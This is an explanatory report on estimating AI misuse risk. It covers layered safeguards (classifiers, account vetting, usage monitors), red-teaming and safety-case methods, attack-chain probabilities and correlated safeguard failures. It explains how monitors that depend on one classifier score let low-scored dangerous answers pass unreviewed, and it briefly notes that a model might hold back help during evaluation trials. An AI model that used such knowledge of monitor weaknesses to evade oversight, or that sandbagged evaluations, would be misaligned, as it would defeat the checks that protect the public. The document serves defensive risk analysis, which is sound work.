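Three of the four safeguards at step 2 depend on the same classifier score, so the step is less well defended than it looks. The classifier scores each answer for how dangerous it looks. A high score blocks the answer, several high scores suspend the account, and the monitoring staff read only conversations with high scores. If a dangerous answer gets a low score, the user receives it, the account stays open and no reviewer sees the conversation. The company therefore has, in effect, two safeguards at step 2, refusal training and the score, and measurements may show that even these tend to miss the same requests.

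*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a similar arrangement. The developer's classifiers block suspicious requests and log them. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and staff review the worst incidents and report them to the police. Using one log for all of this takes little effort and is sensible, but the bans and reviews are then unlikely to catch what the classifiers miss.

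### When engineers count a safeguard

Chemical engineers face the same difficulty when they count a storage tank's safeguards. Their method, layer-of-protection analysis, has become more popular since the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a book about it in 2001. The engineer takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initial cause will occur, and multiplies that by the chance that each layer of protection fails when needed. If filling a tank goes wrong once in ten years and two layers each fail independently one time in ten, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If both layers instead rely on the same gauge and always fail together, the second adds no protection, and the tank overflows about once in 100 years.

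Because one wrongly counted layer can change the answer tenfold, the industry has rules about what counts. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. AIChE has a longer list that includes integrity, which the consultancy Primatech relates to the risk reduction a layer can reasonably achieve given its design and management. Together these give four tests:

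- *The layer acts on this scenario.* It has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and bring the danger under control in time. An alarm that rings when a tank is nearly full is only part of a layer. The rest is a person who responds and a valve that closes.
- *It works without the other layers.* If it shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with another layer, the two count as one.
- *It is dependable enough to credit.* The engineer needs evidence for the failure rate. For automatic protection that doesn't meet the relevant standard, the British guidance limits the credit to a factor of ten, which means assuming that it fails at least one time in ten.
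- *It is open to audit.* Staff know what could make the layer worse, can test for it, and can show that the tests take place.

Engineers often apply these tests badly to their own plants. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covered 15 analyses that British fuel depots had submitted to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. Many of the analyses failed to show that the layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to share a level gauge or a controller. In 11 of the 15, both layers ended with an operator responding to an alarm. Most used a one-in-ten chance of failure for gauges and for operators, a figure taken from a standard without evidence from the site. Only one included a test of how far its conclusion depended on an assumption. The review relied on paperwork alone, so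 some of the layers may have been better than they looked.

HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes an accident with this cause. A petrol vapour recovery unit had overfill protection, overheating protection and an emergency shutdown, but all three relied on the same control system. When that system failed, the valves stayed open, and petrol flowed through the unit and out of its air stack. On paper the unit had several safety functions, much as the hypothetical AI company has several safeguards at step 2.

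The rule that dependent layers count as one is strict. Jin's *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* points out that in many plants the layers are only partly dependent on one another. For such cases, the British guidance allows engineers to analyze in more detail how each part could fail. An AI company that wants credit for two partly dependent safeguards would have to measure how often both miss the same request.

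### An output classifier, account vetting and a usage monitor

The same tests work for AI safeguards, with some adaptation. An *output classifier* does well on the first test because it finds a dangerous answer and blocks it before the user can read it, without waiting for anyone else to act. It runs only on the company's own servers, so the analyst can't count it as a safeguard when the attacker has stolen the model's weights.

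The classifier passes the independence test only if it works when refusal training has already failed. A separate program can do that, but if the company used the same examples of harmful requests to train the classifier and the model's refusals, a gap in those examples may weaken both. The classifier's dependability is also uncertain if its miss rate comes from a fixed set of test requests. The British guidance warns engineers about such figures because a manufacturer may measure a component in ideal conditions, and it may do considerably worse on site. The classifier is easy to audit, since staff can send it known harmful requests every day, and again after every update, to check that it blocks them.

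*Account vetting* may not be a complete layer. A check that only confirms who the customer is will admit an attacker who gives a real name and has no criminal record. Its main use is to make it harder for banned customers to open another account. Under the British rules, the analyst would treat such a check as an improvement to the ban and give it no separate credit. A stricter scheme, in which the provider asks what customers need the model for and turns some away, can count as a separate layer.

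Vetting does well on independence because it relies on documents rather than the text of conversations. Its dependability is harder to establish. The company learns about the attackers it turned away but seldom about those it let in, and a check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a year later. To audit vetting, the company could recheck a sample of approved customers and hire testers to apply under controlled conditions.

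The first test is the hardest for a *usage monitor* to pass because the monitor acts late. A reviewer who reads a conversation the next morning can't prevent the damage if one answer was enough to cause it, but may close the account in time if the attacker needs weeks of help. The same monitor can therefore count as a safeguard in one scenario and not in another. It also has to include someone with the authority to close accounts, since otherwise it can only report misuse.

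In the table above, the monitor fails the independence test because it relies on the classifier's score. The company could fix this by also having staff read a random sample of conversations, or by looking for patterns across accounts. On dependability, the British guidance allows no credit for occasional, informal checks of tanks by eye, but may allow some for checks at set times under a written procedure. The company can audit its monitor by placing test cases in the records and measuring how long staff take to act on them.

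AIChE's list also includes access security, which concerns who can alter a layer, and management of change, which concerns how the plant reviews alterations. Both matter more for software than for steel valves, because an employee can switch off a classifier in a minute. If someone disables it in April to speed up a slow service, its good test results from March no longer apply.

Like Reason's model, layer-of-protection analysis deals with accidents rather than attackers. A classifier might miss one in ten harmful requests from a standard list but most of those from a person who has practised getting past it, so its failure rate has to be measured in tests with people who are trying to do that.

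### How evaluators test AI safeguards

One procedure for collecting that evidence comes from the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attacker and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. They may keep people with access from getting harmful help, keep attackers from getting access, or keep the other safeguards working over time.
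3. Gather evidence. This can come from red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf, from fixed sets of test requests, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new ways around safeguards keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why, so that outsiders can criticise the reasoning.

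Much of this procedure resembles the chemical tests. The requirement corresponds to the accident scenario, and reassessment is a form of audit. None of the five steps checks whether the safeguards are independent, although a red team that attacks them all together will find some of their shared weaknesses. The procedure also doesn't cover security against theft of the model, so an analyst whose attack tree includes stolen weights needs other evidence for that branch.

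Developers publish results like these in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A claim such as "testers found no reliable way past the safeguards" means little until the reader knows who the testers were, what access they had and how long they spent testing.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, contractors, members of the public who compete for a reward, or a government body. The AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several leading models before and after release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders have less reason to want the safeguards to pass, but their findings may be hard to check. According to techUK (2024), a British trade body, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results. The institute also doesn't intend its evaluations to certify a system as safe or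 unsafe. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers receive a large payment for each success and hold no shares in the developer.

Clymer and colleagues would give testers at least as much information about the safeguards as a real attacker could get. They also compare each answer with one from a version of the model that has no safeguards, because a poor answer may be due to the safeguards or to the model's lack of knowledge. The reader needs to know which safeguards were running during a test. When all of them run together, testers can't tell which safeguard was responsible for the result, so it may no longer hold after the developer replaces one. Testing a single safeguard doesn't show how much the others would have added.

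Testers need a lot of time because the public collectively has so much of it. If ten testers spend 40 hours each and find nothing, 24,000 users could match their 400 hours by trying for one minute each. An hour of a skilled tester's work is worth far more than 60 idle attempts, but some users are skilled too, and one of them may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose keeping a red team working for as long as the model is available, with months to search and permission to look for methods that others are sharing or selling.

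If a tester gets past a safeguard, the developer knows that a person with that skill and access can do it, but if nobody does, the developer knows only that these testers failed in the time they had. Either result is evidence only about whether an attacker can get the model's help, not about whether they could then obtain the DNA or do the laboratory work.

### From testers' effort to a claim about risk

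A developer who has measured how hard it is to get past the safeguards still has to decide whether that is hard enough. One way to argue that it is hard enough is to make a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to help an attacker. Once a model is that capable, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

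Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of such an argument. They assume a model that could give real help, offered through an interface that the developer controls. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a limit on the harm it is willing to add, such as a number of expected deaths a year, and defends three claims:

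1. The model can push the risk over the limit in only one way, by helping novices along one particular route.
2. The risk from that route stays below the limit as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies.
3. The safeguards will stay in place.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker on this route would need. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many requests succeed against the hours spent. The developer also grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

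Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team cannot try. The red team faces the classifiers and the threat of bans together, so a request that the classifiers miss brings no penalty. The measured effort therefore includes the effect of the dependence between these safeguards, which multiplying their separate miss rates would leave out.

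The next stage converts effort into risk. The formula is the usual product of attempts, chance of success and harm, except that the chance now depends on how long an attacker spends:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* is the harm from one success, *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how attempts are spread over different lengths of time. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The uplift is then the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model at all.

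The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same requests take *r*/*Q* + *E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the extra time predicted from the red team's results. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, gets five a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Ten attackers try each year, and a success kills 1,000 people. If 40% of attackers are willing to spend the 20 days, the unprotected model leads to 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 400 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that with safeguards in place, the red team needs 60 extra days to get the 100 answers. If only 5% of attackers would persist for the full 80 days, expected deaths fall to 50 a year. If novices would cause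 30 deaths a year without any model, the uplift is 20, and a developer with a limit of 25 could release the model.

The case must also cover changes after release. The developer promises not to deploy a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit, to keep testing, and to correct any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices still needed time to complete an attack. The result depends on the numbers they chose, and they say the approach doesn't yet work for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

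### How long attackers would persist

Some of the premises are well supported, because the developer can hire able testers, pay them well, and check that the safeguards in the test match those in use. The developer needs to reassess others for each new model. For example, Clymer and colleagues judged in May 2025 that language models couldn't reliably fake good behaviour during safety testing, but later models may be able to.

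Critics could challenge the claim that the red team's effort is no greater than a real attacker's. Testers may be more skilled than the average novice, but a novice who finds a working method online needs hardly any skill. In the example above, if the true delay is 40 days rather than 60, the attacker needs 60 days in all. If 10% would persist that long, the expected deaths rise to 100 and the uplift to 70, almost three times the limit. Clymer and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their red team searches for published methods, the developer pays people who report new ones, and the one-month rule limits how long a new method stays useful. These measures could fail, but a developer can monitor whether they work.

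The weakest premise is the estimate of how long attackers would persist. The model assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so safeguards can reduce the risk only if some attackers give up or run out of time. In the example, the safeguards cut expected deaths from 400 to 50 entirely because 40% of attackers would spend 20 days and only 5% would spend 80. If 15% would spend 80 days, expected deaths would be 150 and the uplift would be 120, with the same red-team measurements.

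Nobody has good data on how long attackers would persist. Few people have attempted attacks of this kind, and those who gave up early probably left no record. Clymer and colleagues support the numbers in their model only with "expert assessment". The developer can't solve the problem by assuming the worst, because if every attacker would persist for 80 days, the model predicts the same number of deaths with the safeguards as without them, and no amount of red-teaming could justify a release.

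One reply to this objection is that a safeguard leading to an arrest does more than delay the attacker, and the model doesn't count that benefit. Clymer and colleagues also call theirs a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but argue that it is still more useful than having none. That seems right for comparing options, since a developer without a model still has to guess how patient attackers are, but doesn't write the guess down. The model is much less convincing as proof that the risk is below a particular number.

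A developer could present the case more honestly by reporting the uplift under several assumptions about how long attackers persist. Chambers and colleagues found this kind of check in only one of their 15 fuel-depot analyses. The developer could also rely more on changes in how much effort the red team needs than on the final risk figure. If the effort needed for the same set of requests falls from 60 days to 40, the safeguards have become weaker, and the developer can start repairing them without knowing how many attackers would have persisted for 80 days.

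## Estimating the chance that the whole route succeeds

An analyst who has listed the steps and tested the safeguards can estimate an attacker's chance of completing the whole route by multiplying the step probabilities together. Finding the right probabilities is much harder than multiplying them. In one published case, two estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of seven.

### Multiplying the step probabilities

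Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at an attack with three steps. Of these, 600 get through the first step, 300 of the 600 get through the second, and 60 of the 300 get through the third. The step probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.06, which matches the 60 successes in 1,000 attempts. In general:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact even if the steps affect one another, because each p already accounts for the earlier steps.

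Multiplying the chances of success at each step usually gives the wrong result if the analyst uses unconditional figures, which are averages over everyone who might try a step, including people who would never have got that far. Suppose half of the attackers are experts, who complete each of five steps with a chance of 0.9, and half are novices, who complete each with a chance of 0.1. The average chance at every step is 0.5, and multiplying five of these gives 0.03. But the experts complete the whole attack with a chance of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the novices almost never do, so the true figure for the group is about 0.30, almost ten times higher. The error arises because nine in ten of the attackers who get through the first step are experts, which raises the chance at the second step to 0.82.

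The error can also go the other way. An attacker who breaks into a network noisily may alert its defenders, which makes the later steps harder. A test that starts with the attacker already inside leaves out this effect, so it would overestimate the chance of success.

Defining the attacker precisely removes some of the problem, because a group of similar attackers has fewer hidden differences in skill. Anterola and colleagues do this in their biological chain, giving separate probabilities for each type of attacker. They don't do it in their cyber chain, where they say they neglect correlation between stages. The formula is exact in both cases, but the cyber result may still be wrong because of its inputs.

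Experts also find it difficult to imagine a long series of earlier successes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues asked them to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. This is enough if nobody can complete a step before completing all the earlier ones. It is less reliable when attackers can take the steps in a different order, which the team's model allows.

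For a step with safeguards, the probability also has to include the chance that every layer guarding it misses.

### From the chance of success to expected harm

The chance of success is one of the three terms in expected harm, the average harm that an analyst predicts for a year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 200 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $1 million of damage with each success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An analyst who considers several routes adds up the expected harm from each, counting any overlap only once.

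"Attempt" has to mean the same thing in the first two terms, the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Barrett and colleagues found a claim of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 for each person they thought was involved, with only a handful of successes. That figure probably counts every email or automated scan. Barrett and colleagues counted an attempt only once the attackers had chosen a vulnerable company and tried to get in, and they estimated 200 attempts a year for a group of about ten people. Either definition works, but taking the number of attempts from one and the chance of success from the other would make the estimate wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

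Multiplying the averages also tends to make the estimate too low if the terms rise together. For example, more people may try an attack when it becomes easier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that their method doesn't measure this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

An expected figure also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A certain loss of ten lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected harm, but a government would prepare for them differently. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. They also think their own method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, because experts have little sense of how likely or how large these losses are.

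### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps of the attack, and the harm from a success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as test scores, to serve as indicators.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
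6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The estimates without AI come from crime statistics, past cases and expert review, and they can require a lot of guesswork. One of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios concerns criminal groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. To estimate how many such groups exist, the team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use other people's ransomware in return for a share of the takings. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups with the right level of skill, and that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size. Of the remainder, they assumed that 40% both locked and stole their victims' data, and that 29% of those got in by exploiting a software flaw. This left about ten groups. Lower and higher assumptions gave one group and 40 groups, so this term alone could change the expected harm by a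 factor of 40.

Expert review catches some mistakes. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 probabilities with the reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the falsified figures may have been further from the truth than an honest mistake would be.

The fourth stage requires an indicator because nobody can directly observe how much a new model helps criminals. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and work on any model. A benchmark also has to be relevant to the attack, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models don't already get nearly everything right. Barrett and colleagues looked at about two dozen and chose two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench,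 which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests how well a model can trick a person, which several of the nine scenarios depend on.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues reported a best score of about 60% on Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and excluded the benchmark as too easy.

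To connect scores to attacks, the team asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step using a model that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

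*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, explains that the field relies on experts because many AI risks have no precedent, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates successfully for nuclear power plants. The comparison supports the procedure of asking experts more than the estimates they give, since nuclear experts know much more about how their equipment fails than anyone knows about how criminals would use future AI models.

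The nine experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. Some were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. Experts would be expected to give wider ranges when they disagree with most of the others, but the correlation between disagreement and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter.

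Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Barrett and colleagues asked a language model to play five security experts. On the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

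In the last stage, a computer draws a value for every term from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different draws and different experts. This technique, a Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of possible results instead of a single number. The range covers only the uncertainty the experts reported, so it doesn't account for a missing step or a mistake they all made.

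Barrett and colleagues found that AI models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. To account for safeguards, the researchers suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets such access, which red-teaming could help to estimate.

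### A cyber example with two answers

The table below lists the step probabilities that Anterola and colleagues borrowed from the ransomware scenario for their network takeover. The last column shows the chance that an attempt is still going after each step.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: choose and study the target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
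| Initial access: get into the network | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution: run malicious code | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation: gain an administrator's powers | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement: spread to other machines | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Collection: gather valuable data | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Exfiltration: copy the data out | 0.85 | 0.104 |
| Impact: do the damage or collect the money | 0.80 | 0.084 |

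Reconnaissance has a probability of 1 because a group that fails at it never launches an attempt. Barrett and colleagues already account for such failures in the number of attempts, so including them here would count them twice.

Every step has at least an even chance of succeeding, but the whole attack succeeds only about one time in 12. Long chains tend to produce small probabilities, and they also magnify small errors. If the seven uncertain probabilities were each 10% higher (0.66 instead of 0.60, for example), the result would almost double, to 0.16.

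The second answer comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute called The Last Ones, in which an AI model attacks a simulated company network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine groups, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. The model works on its own with standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

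| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

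The result for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat both this and the 0.084 from the table of steps as estimates of the chance of completing the full chain. They call the sevenfold difference an open question and use 0.60 in their estimate of total harm.

### Why the answers differ

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.26 to 0.88 (95% interval), and an earlier evaluation of the same model produced only three. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate below 0.05 for the models released in late 2025 and February 2026 that never reached the end, but a model with a true rate of 0.2 would also fail ten runs in a row about 11% of the time. Luck can't explain the gap between a true rate of 0.084 and six successes in ten, however, because the chance of six or more successes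 at that rate is less than one in 10,000.

Another possible cause of the gap is that the step probabilities were borrowed from a different attack. Anterola and colleagues checked this by varying the probabilities of the two steps at which models had the most trouble in the simulation. When lateral movement ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 and exfiltration from 0.70 to 0.95, the product ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12. The true value could easily be outside this range, because the other steps stayed fixed. But even if lateral movement and exfiltration always succeeded, the product would rise only to 0.15, so most of the gap must come from somewhere else.

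Part of the difference arises because the two figures cover different parts of the attack. The simulation uses one fixed way into the network, but real attackers have to find one. It also ends when the model has the data, while the table continues to the damage or the payment. Without the initial access and impact steps, the product is 0.17, which is still less than a third of 0.60.

The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in the attacker and the target. The step probabilities describe criminals who attack many real companies with varied defences, while the simulation tests one AI model against one network whose designers made sure the attack was possible. A real company might have staff who notice the intruder and shut the attack down. Success in the simulation rose by up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off, so an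 attacker with a larger budget might do better than 0.60. If the borrowed probabilities describe criminals without AI, some of the gap is also uplift from AI.

The simulation is therefore better evidence of what the model can do, while the experts' figures are closer to the conditions of a real crime. Neither shows how often criminals with this model would succeed against real companies. An analyst who has to give an answer should do the rest of the calculation separately with each and report how much the results differ.

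### From the route to a release decision

In this case the choice matters less than one might expect. Anterola and colleagues assume that criminals without AI make 50,000 attempts a year to take over company networks, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would add 10% more attempts, and that these would succeed with a chance of 0.60:

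5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

They do the same for nine other routes, from simple phishing to attacks on national infrastructure, and arrive at $67.9 billion a year of additional harm. Most of this, $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. The two routes that use the 0.60 contribute $18 billion. If they used 0.084 instead, they would contribute $2.5 billion, and the total would be about $52 billion.

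The example's third figure for the chance of success, 0.50 for criminals without AI, is six times the product of the step probabilities. Anterola and colleagues chose this figure rather than measuring it. They set the attempts, success rates and losses for the ten routes so that the total harm would be $500 billion, an outside estimate of what cybercrime costs the world in a year. That estimate has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

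The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives to the 50,000 existing attempts. If AI also raised their success rate from 0.50 to 0.60, the additional harm on this route would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The team leaves out AI's help to defenders too, but calculates that the total would fall to $30.7 billion if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the additional harm from the common crimes.

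Next, they apply their multipliers for the release condition. In principle, each multiplier combines how much access attackers have to the model, how much of its ability remains available, how fast they can use it, and how likely they are to avoid detection, with an allowance for leaks.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
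| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | close to 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies widely because it depends on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues expect few petty criminals to pass an identity check, but a state intelligence service could pose as a legitimate company.

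Measured against the team's reference level of $1 billion a year, a public interface looks unacceptable and vetted access looks acceptable. Safeguards would have to cut the exposure by about 98.5% to bring it from $67.9 billion to $1 billion. The finding about the public interface is fairly robust, because the central estimate could be 60 times too high and still exceed $1 billion. The finding about vetted customers follows almost directly from the multipliers, which nobody has measured. To rely on those multipliers, a company would need to know how often its identity checks let the wrong people in, how often attackers get past its monitoring, and how easily they can steal an approved customer's account.

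Anterola and colleagues describe most of their inputs as their own "priors", meaning starting assumptions that evidence should replace, and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. They also skipped the Monte Carlo stage, so their totals are single figures without ranges. Even the first digit of the $67.9 billion figure is uncertain.

### Why biology gets no number

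Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but decline to put numbers in it. With cybercrime, analysts can compare an estimate with records of break-ins and losses and correct it if it is far off. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history. Experts can still estimate each stage, but they have no useful records of attempts, success rates or deaths to check their estimates against.

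Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network, where a model attempts the whole attack and either succeeds or fails. The available tests cover only parts of the chain, and their results are mixed. Models do so well on written questions about planning that some of these tests are no longer useful. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. But a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which teams planned attacks, found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and those made with the internet alone.

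Trials by the AI company Anthropic come closest to covering the whole chain, although they stop at laboratory work. People who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it, and those helped by Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as well. Evaluators judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that a model might recognise the trial as a test and give less help than it could.

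Even a reliable ratio wouldn't give the chance of a successful attack. If AI doubles an attacker's chance, the result could be two in a million or two in a hundred, depending on the chance without AI.

Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that would justify extra safeguards, but they don't give a number for the overall chance of success. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, with ranges, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Extra safeguards would be justified if AI raised the overall chance of success by more than a threshold fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and if the increase came mainly from the physical and practical stages. Nobody has yet published suitable estimates for those stages. Declining to give a number seems right, since decision-makers might have treated an invented one as a finding. But a company still has to decide whether to release its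 model, and without a number it has to rely on the partial tests.

### Repeated attempts

The calculations so far give the chance that one attempt succeeds. A determined attacker may try again, and a small chance per attempt can grow quickly. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

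The result is very different if failure is dangerous for the attacker. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 20% chance of permanent removal, for example through an arrest. To succeed on the third attempt, the attacker has to fail twice, escape removal both times, and then succeed. The chance of failing and escaping is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 each time. Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on without limit gives:

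0.01 × (1 + 0.792 + 0.792² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.792) = 0.048

An attacker with unlimited time therefore succeeds with a chance of only 4.8%. The reason is that they make fewer than five attempts on average before they either succeed or lose the chance to try again. If *r* is the chance of removal after a failure, the general formula is:

P(eventual success) = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

In this example, doubling the chance of removal to 40% cuts the attacker's overall chance of success to about 2.5%. Halving the chance that each attempt succeeds has almost the same effect. A safeguard that identifies attackers can therefore be as useful as one that blocks more of their attempts.

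Both calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold:

- *Each attempt is a fresh draw.* A 1% success rate could mean that every attacker gets lucky one time in 100. It could also mean that one attacker in 100 has a method that works and the other 99 will always fail. In the second case, 100 attempts by the same person still have only a 1% chance.
- *The chance stays the same.* Attackers learn from their failures, which raises it. Defenders also learn, and may repair a weakness after seeing someone probe it.
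- *Removal is permanent.* A banned user may open a new account. If half of those removed come back at once, the effective chance of removal is 10%, and the attacker's overall chance rises to about 9%.
- *Failures are visible.* The 20% applies to every failed attempt. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the model at home, as with open weights, can fail there as often as they like without anyone knowing.

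Removing individual attackers also gives less protection against a large number of them. If 100 people each have a 4.8% chance of eventual success, about five will succeed on average. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. The 99% figure matters more for an attack that would be catastrophic even once.

An analyst who includes repeated attempts in the expected harm formula has to avoid counting them twice. The 100 attackers in this example make about 480 attempts between them. Multiplying 100 attackers by the 4.8% chance per attacker, or 480 attempts by the 1% chance per attempt, gives about five successes. Multiplying 480 attempts by 4.8% would count the repeated attempts twice and give 23.

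## Testing whether safeguards fail together

When several safeguards guard the same step, the attacker's chance of completing it depends on how often all of them miss the same attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies their miss rates. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 1%. The calculation is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

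### What a correlation does to the joint miss rate

Let X₁ equal 1 if the first layer misses an attack and 0 if it stops it, and let X₂ do the same for the second layer. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives:

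P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a variable that is always 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

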